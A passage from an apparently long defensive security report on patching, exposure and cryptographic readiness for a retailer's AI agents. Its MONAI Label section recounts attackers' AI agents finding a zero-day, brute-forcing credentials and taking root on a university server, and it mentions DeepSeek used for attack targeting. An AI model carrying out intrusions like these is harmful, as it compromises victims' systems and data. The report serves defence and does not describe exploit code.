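This order doesn't fully suit agents. AWS wipes a microVM's memory at the end of each session, so the retailer's logs may be the only evidence left by the second step. Six hours is also a long time to wait when an agent can send money. The retailer can immediately make the payment system refuse the agent's refunds, without touching the agent's machine or any evidence on it.

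The final steps depend on how far back the logs go. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), warns that the usual 90 days is too short. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 data went undetected for 14 days, but one espionage tool stayed in place for nearly 400. That tool was on network devices, not in agents, so keeping the refund agent's full-text logs for 90 days still seems reasonable if the retailer keeps the metadata for more than a year.

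### A simple model of exposure

The exposure window is the time between a flaw becoming usable by attackers and its being fixed or contained in a given organisation. If attacks that could succeed arrive at random at an average rate of r per day for each agent, the chance that at least one arrives within a window of W days is 1 − e^(−rW). With N agents that attackers can reach:

expected number of compromised agents = N × (1 − e^(−rW))

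The table uses r = 0.1, or one attack on each agent every ten days. All the numbers are invented.

| Exposure window | Twelve reachable agents | One reachable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| 1 day | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A retailer that patches within a day and exposes only one agent expects about 0.1 compromised agents, compared with 9.0 for a retailer that takes two weeks and exposes all twelve. At this attack rate, either measure alone provides much of the reduction. If attacks are ten times as frequent, a retailer that patches within a day but exposes all twelve agents still expects 7.6 to be compromised, while a retailer that exposes only one can lose at most that one. Limiting exposure therefore becomes more important as attacks become more frequent.

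Real rates can be far higher than 0.1. Computer Weekly reports that when AWS puts a decoy with a new vulnerability online, someone scans it within 90 seconds and attacks it within three minutes. At one attack every three minutes, even an hour's delay would make a break-in almost certain. But an agent behind a login on a private network should see far fewer attacks than an openly exposed decoy.

The model assumes a constant rate, but in practice the rate usually jumps when someone publishes a working attack. The model also treats attacks as independent, which they aren't. If one campaign hits all twelve agents at the same moment, the average number lost after 14 days is still 9.0, but the retailer has a 75% chance of losing all twelve and a 25% chance of losing none.

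The model also gives a compromised stock-keeping agent the same weight as a compromised refund agent, and it assumes that an attacker can't move from one agent to another. With a role as broad as AgentCore's old default, which allowed such movement, compromising any one of the twelve agents would compromise them all. The one-day figure would then be about 8.4 instead of 1.1, so quick patching would achieve little.

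### How fast attackers and defenders are

In the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, the most common way in was exploiting a vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It was the first time in the study's 19 years that exploits had overtaken stolen credentials. Mandiant had already ranked exploits first for six years running, and attributed 32% of intrusions to them in 2025.

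Patching slowed over the same period. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue and took a median of 43 days to do so. The median was previously 32 days, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data that Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon.

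| Measure | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Time to fix a flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Mean time from patch to first exploitation (Mandiant) | −1 day | −7 days |

The teams don't seem to have slowed down. In Qualys's data, the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells tools for this, but the growth in cases is still a good reason to automate at least the routine repairs.

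Mandiant's figure of −7 days means that, on average, attackers used a flaw a week before its patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average for 2018 as 63 days after the patch. But one very early attack can distort a mean. If attackers began using nine flaws 14 days after the patch and a tenth 196 days before it, the mean would also be −7, yet installing each patch within two days of its release would have protected against the attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

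Relying on patches alone is riskier when attackers know about a flaw before a patch exists. If attackers in the model know about the flaw seven days before the patch comes out, and the retailer takes one day to install it, they have eight days to exploit the flaw instead of one. The expected number of compromised agents then rises from 1.1 to 6.6 out of twelve. The retailer can't shorten the first seven days, but it can reduce how many agents outsiders can reach.

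### What AI-driven discovery changes

Most of these figures are probably too optimistic for late 2026 because they describe a period before AI had much effect on how flaws are found. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

AI can increase the rate of attacks and also let them start earlier, by helping attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to fix it. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with AI and planned to use against many targets at once. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told Help Net Security that criminals' best option is to deploy a zero-day quickly, because extortion makes it hard to use one for long (*Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely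 built with AI*, 2026).

AI also helps attackers choose targets faster. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an attacker who used DeepSeek to do what Unit 42 called "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". The model's attempts to break in failed, but the attacker used older manual methods to run commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a notebook program.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but somebody still has to fix them. The Center for Internet Security argues that more flaws are now reported than can be handled, and cites two programmes that paid for reports and have closed, one of them at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The retailer should therefore expect more patches, and more flaws that stay unfixed because a small project can't keep up.

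### How exposure changes an official deadline

In June, CISA (2026) replaced its patching rules for federal agencies, citing the effect of AI on reaction times. The new directive sets each deadline according to whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control. The table shows some of the combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

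| Type of flaw | Publicly exposed system | System that isn't exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No known use, automatable, total control | 3 days | 60 days |
| No known use, not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next scheduled upgrade |
| Known use, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Known use, not automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Known use, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |

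A private network can thus extend the time allowed to fix a vulnerability from three days to two months. The exception is the last row, where CISA doesn't trust any network boundary enough to allow more time.

The directive doesn't bind the retailer, but the retailer could use the table to set its own deadlines. It would have to answer the first question carefully. Outsiders can't connect directly to its support agent, which runs behind a private endpoint, but the website passes the agent whatever shoppers type. If an attacker can trigger a flaw with text in a message, the retailer should treat the agent as exposed.

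Agencies have to meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (Wiley Rein, 2026) calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch. One such flaw emerged before the deadlines took effect.

### MONAI Label: an unknown flaw and no fix to install

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans. In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers' AI agents had found a previously unknown flaw in it and taken over a university's server. The university ran the software itself, so this wasn't a failure of a managed AI platform. But a company that runs its own model gateway or tool server is in much the same position.

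Amazon learned of the attack because the attackers had left their control panel open to the internet without a password. According to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), the operator gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to get command access. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server, but both attempts failed. On the third target, which ran MONAI Label, they went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

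The 11 minutes don't cover the whole break-in. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents gained root access in a later session. A second university may also have lost control of a network, but Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attack begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' control panel |
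| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the source code |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 21 November | The newest version available to install still has the flaw |
| 23 November | CISA lists the flaw and gives federal agencies three days |

An organisation that relied on CISA's catalogue would have learned of the flaw 76 days after the attack began. Even then, it might have had no patched release to install. The fix was in the source code, but most users install packaged releases, and the latest of those dated from 2024.

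Several ordinary security controls would have helped even if nobody knew about the flaw. MONAI Label doesn't require a login by default, and the attackers could reach the server over the network. A login or a private network would probably have kept them out, since the same agents made no progress against the server with passwords. The program also ran under an account that let them get root access, so a more limited account would have reduced the damage. An egress rule could have blocked the server's connection back to the attackers.

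The maintainers have confirmed the flaw, but the claims about the agents' speed and independence come from Amazon, which sells cloud security services. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon found no earlier fix, advisory or mention in vulnerability databases, which is solid evidence that the flaw was previously unknown. Amazon has only moderate confidence in the attribution to a China-linked group.

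### What to do when there is no patch

A compensating control reduces the risk from a flaw until someone can fix it. For MONAI Label, The Hacker News recommends blocking untrusted network access with firewall rules, turning on the login and limiting what a compromised server could reach. A hard-to-guess web address isn't enough to protect the server.

The retailer should treat a compensating control like an exception to its launch test, with an owner, an expiry date and proof that it works. If the control is a firewall rule, someone should check that it blocks connections from outside. The expiry date matters because a temporary rule can hide the flaw from the people who should fix it, and an engineer who later removes the rule to solve another problem would expose the server again.

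A provider that disputes a flaw may never issue a patch or a CVE number, so neither a scanner nor CISA's catalogue would alert the retailer. AgentCore's default role kept its broad permissions for months while AWS and Zenity Labs disagreed about it, but customers could have replaced the role on the first day. In a dispute like this, the retailer can try to reproduce the reported behaviour in a test account. If it succeeds, it can restrict the role or the network route on its own, without having to decide who is right.

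A strong baseline helps only with settings that the customer controls. Customers of Google's Dialogflow CX could neither see nor change the shared environment that Varonis attacked. In such a case, customers can only move sensitive agents into separate projects, turn off the feature or accept the risk until the provider acts.

### When the details are secret

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December 2026 about flaws that customers can't look up (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They aren't publishing their methods or naming the algorithms.

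According to the statement, the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. The weaknesses are probably in the existing methods for agreeing on keys and signing data, because the post-quantum standards replace those methods, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

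A retailer can prepare with a cryptographic inventory, a list of the algorithms it uses, where it uses them and who can replace them. A few entries might look like this:

| Where the retailer uses cryptography | What an attacker could do if the method failed | Who has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between the website and the support agent | Read shoppers' questions | AWS and the retailer |
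| Shoppers' signed tokens | Forge a token and see another shopper's orders | The retailer |
| Signatures on agent images | Get hostile code past the deployment check | The retailer |
| Connection to the parcel company | Read addresses and the retailer's permanent key | The parcel company and the retailer |

Each entry should also name the algorithm, the key length and the software library that supplies it. The retailer can then see which systems already use post-quantum standards. If someone later announces a weakness in an algorithm, the retailer will be able to find the affected systems in minutes by searching the inventory. Without the inventory, it would have to ask each team and supplier while attackers also knew about the weakness.

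The inventory also helps the retailer decide what to change first. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption method is broken. A shopper's token that expires after 15 minutes would be worthless by then, but the permanent key to the parcel company might still work, and people's addresses don't change often. The retailer should therefore schedule the parcel company connection early. That connection also needs the most lead time, because the retailer can't upgrade the parcel company's servers.

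Until that connection is ready, the retailer can replace the permanent key regularly, send fewer personal details and use private links, which give outsiders less chance to record the traffic. These measures don't require knowing which algorithm is weak. But they wouldn't stop someone who could forge a signature, a problem that only a new signature method would fix permanently.

### Do baselines cause fewer incidents?

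Strong baselines seem to have large benefits in insurance data. Marsh McLennan (2023), an insurance broker and adviser, found that organisations that automatically apply baseline security settings to their servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident. This measure had by far the strongest link to fewer incidents of any in the study.

The British scheme Cyber Essentials certifies organisations that have five basic protections. *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* lists these as firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, access control and protection against malware. A government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

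Neither figure shows how much the controls themselves achieved. Marsh McLennan looked for correlations between companies' insurance claims and their answers to self-assessment questionnaires. A company that automates its server setup probably also has more staff and better backups. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations had the certificate. Those that volunteer for it are likely to be unusually careful.

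An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, and certification doesn't affect either rate. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the claim rates are 1.9% and 8.2%. Certified firms would then make 77% fewer claims than uncertified ones, even though certification prevented none.

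Other biases make security measures look worse than they are. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, explains that companies with more security often report more attacks, because many invest only after a breach. In a later working paper, Gandal and Moore (2026) found that attacked firms went on to adopt more security measures than firms that had not been attacked. Company size is another source of bias. *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023), a study published by the security-ratings company Bitsight, links better practices to fewer reported incidents but also finds that larger companies are at greater risk. Large companies can usually afford more security, so a comparison that ignores size could make good security look harmful.

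One way around these problems is to use an instrumental variable, something that pushes some firms to adopt a measure but doesn't otherwise affect whether attackers hit them. Gandal and colleagues used survey questions about an Israeli cybersecurity directive as their instrument. This method is better than a plain comparison, but it fails if the firms that know about a directive are also the more careful ones. When the researchers began, they knew of no econometric evidence that investing in security reduces the chance of an incident.

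Marsh's later results are more modest than its sixfold difference. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that companies that rehearse their response to incidents were 13% less likely to have a serious one. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with software that detects attacks was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. These are still correlations, but the gradual pattern in the second result is harder to explain by a single difference between careful and careless firms.

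All these studies concern ordinary company systems, mostly before agents were common. Attacks themselves are better evidence about controls on an agent's role or network. For example, a stolen key that works only from the supplier's network addresses will fail on the thief's laptop, and we can establish that without insurance data. But we can't estimate from such cases how many incidents a baseline would prevent in a year, which the retailer would need to know to compare the baseline's benefit with its cost.

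### Shared flaws, bad patches and too much paperwork

A flaw in a managed platform can affect every customer. Even a retailer with perfect settings would have had the flaw in AWS's harness. If the retailer ran everything itself, it would avoid this shared risk but be responsible for every patch, and Verizon's figures suggest that many companies would be slow to install them. The platform is probably still the safer choice for a small retailer.

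The retailer can limit the damage from a shared flaw by keeping some checks outside the platform. If the payment system runs elsewhere and enforces its own refund limits, a failure in the agent runtime can't remove them. Keeping a copy of the most important logs with another provider would help the investigation. Moving half the agents to a second cloud seems less worthwhile, since the retailer would then have to configure two sets of roles and networks correctly.

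Urgent patches can also break working systems. A broken stock-keeping agent might cost the retailer more than a flaw that nobody exploits. But few patches have to be urgent. According to Tenable, CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day category, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The retailer's proportions may differ, since this was a single agency and CISA was testing its own rule.

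Strong containment gives the retailer time to test a patch. The retailer could cut the support agent's outside connection on Monday, try the patch on a small share of conversations on Tuesday and restore the connection on Wednesday. Automatic patching is reasonable for the support agent if the tests are good, because a fault would mostly annoy shoppers. A person should approve each update to the refund agent, because its faults can cost money.

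The objection that compliance work takes time away from response is harder to answer with data. It is plausible in a small company, where the same two or three engineers fill in the forms and install the patches. Qualys's figures show that organisations fixed 30% more cases before CISA listed the flaws than a year earlier, but the share fixed that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1% because the total number of cases grew faster. Keeping unnecessary records leaves less time for this work. None of the insurance studies measures how often that happens.

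The retailer can at least keep only the records that someone would use in an emergency, such as the component inventory, the timed rehearsal of stopping an agent and the traced test refund. It could drop a monthly presentation of compliance percentages, which no one would use in an emergency. It could also put one engineer on call each week and give that person no compliance work that week.
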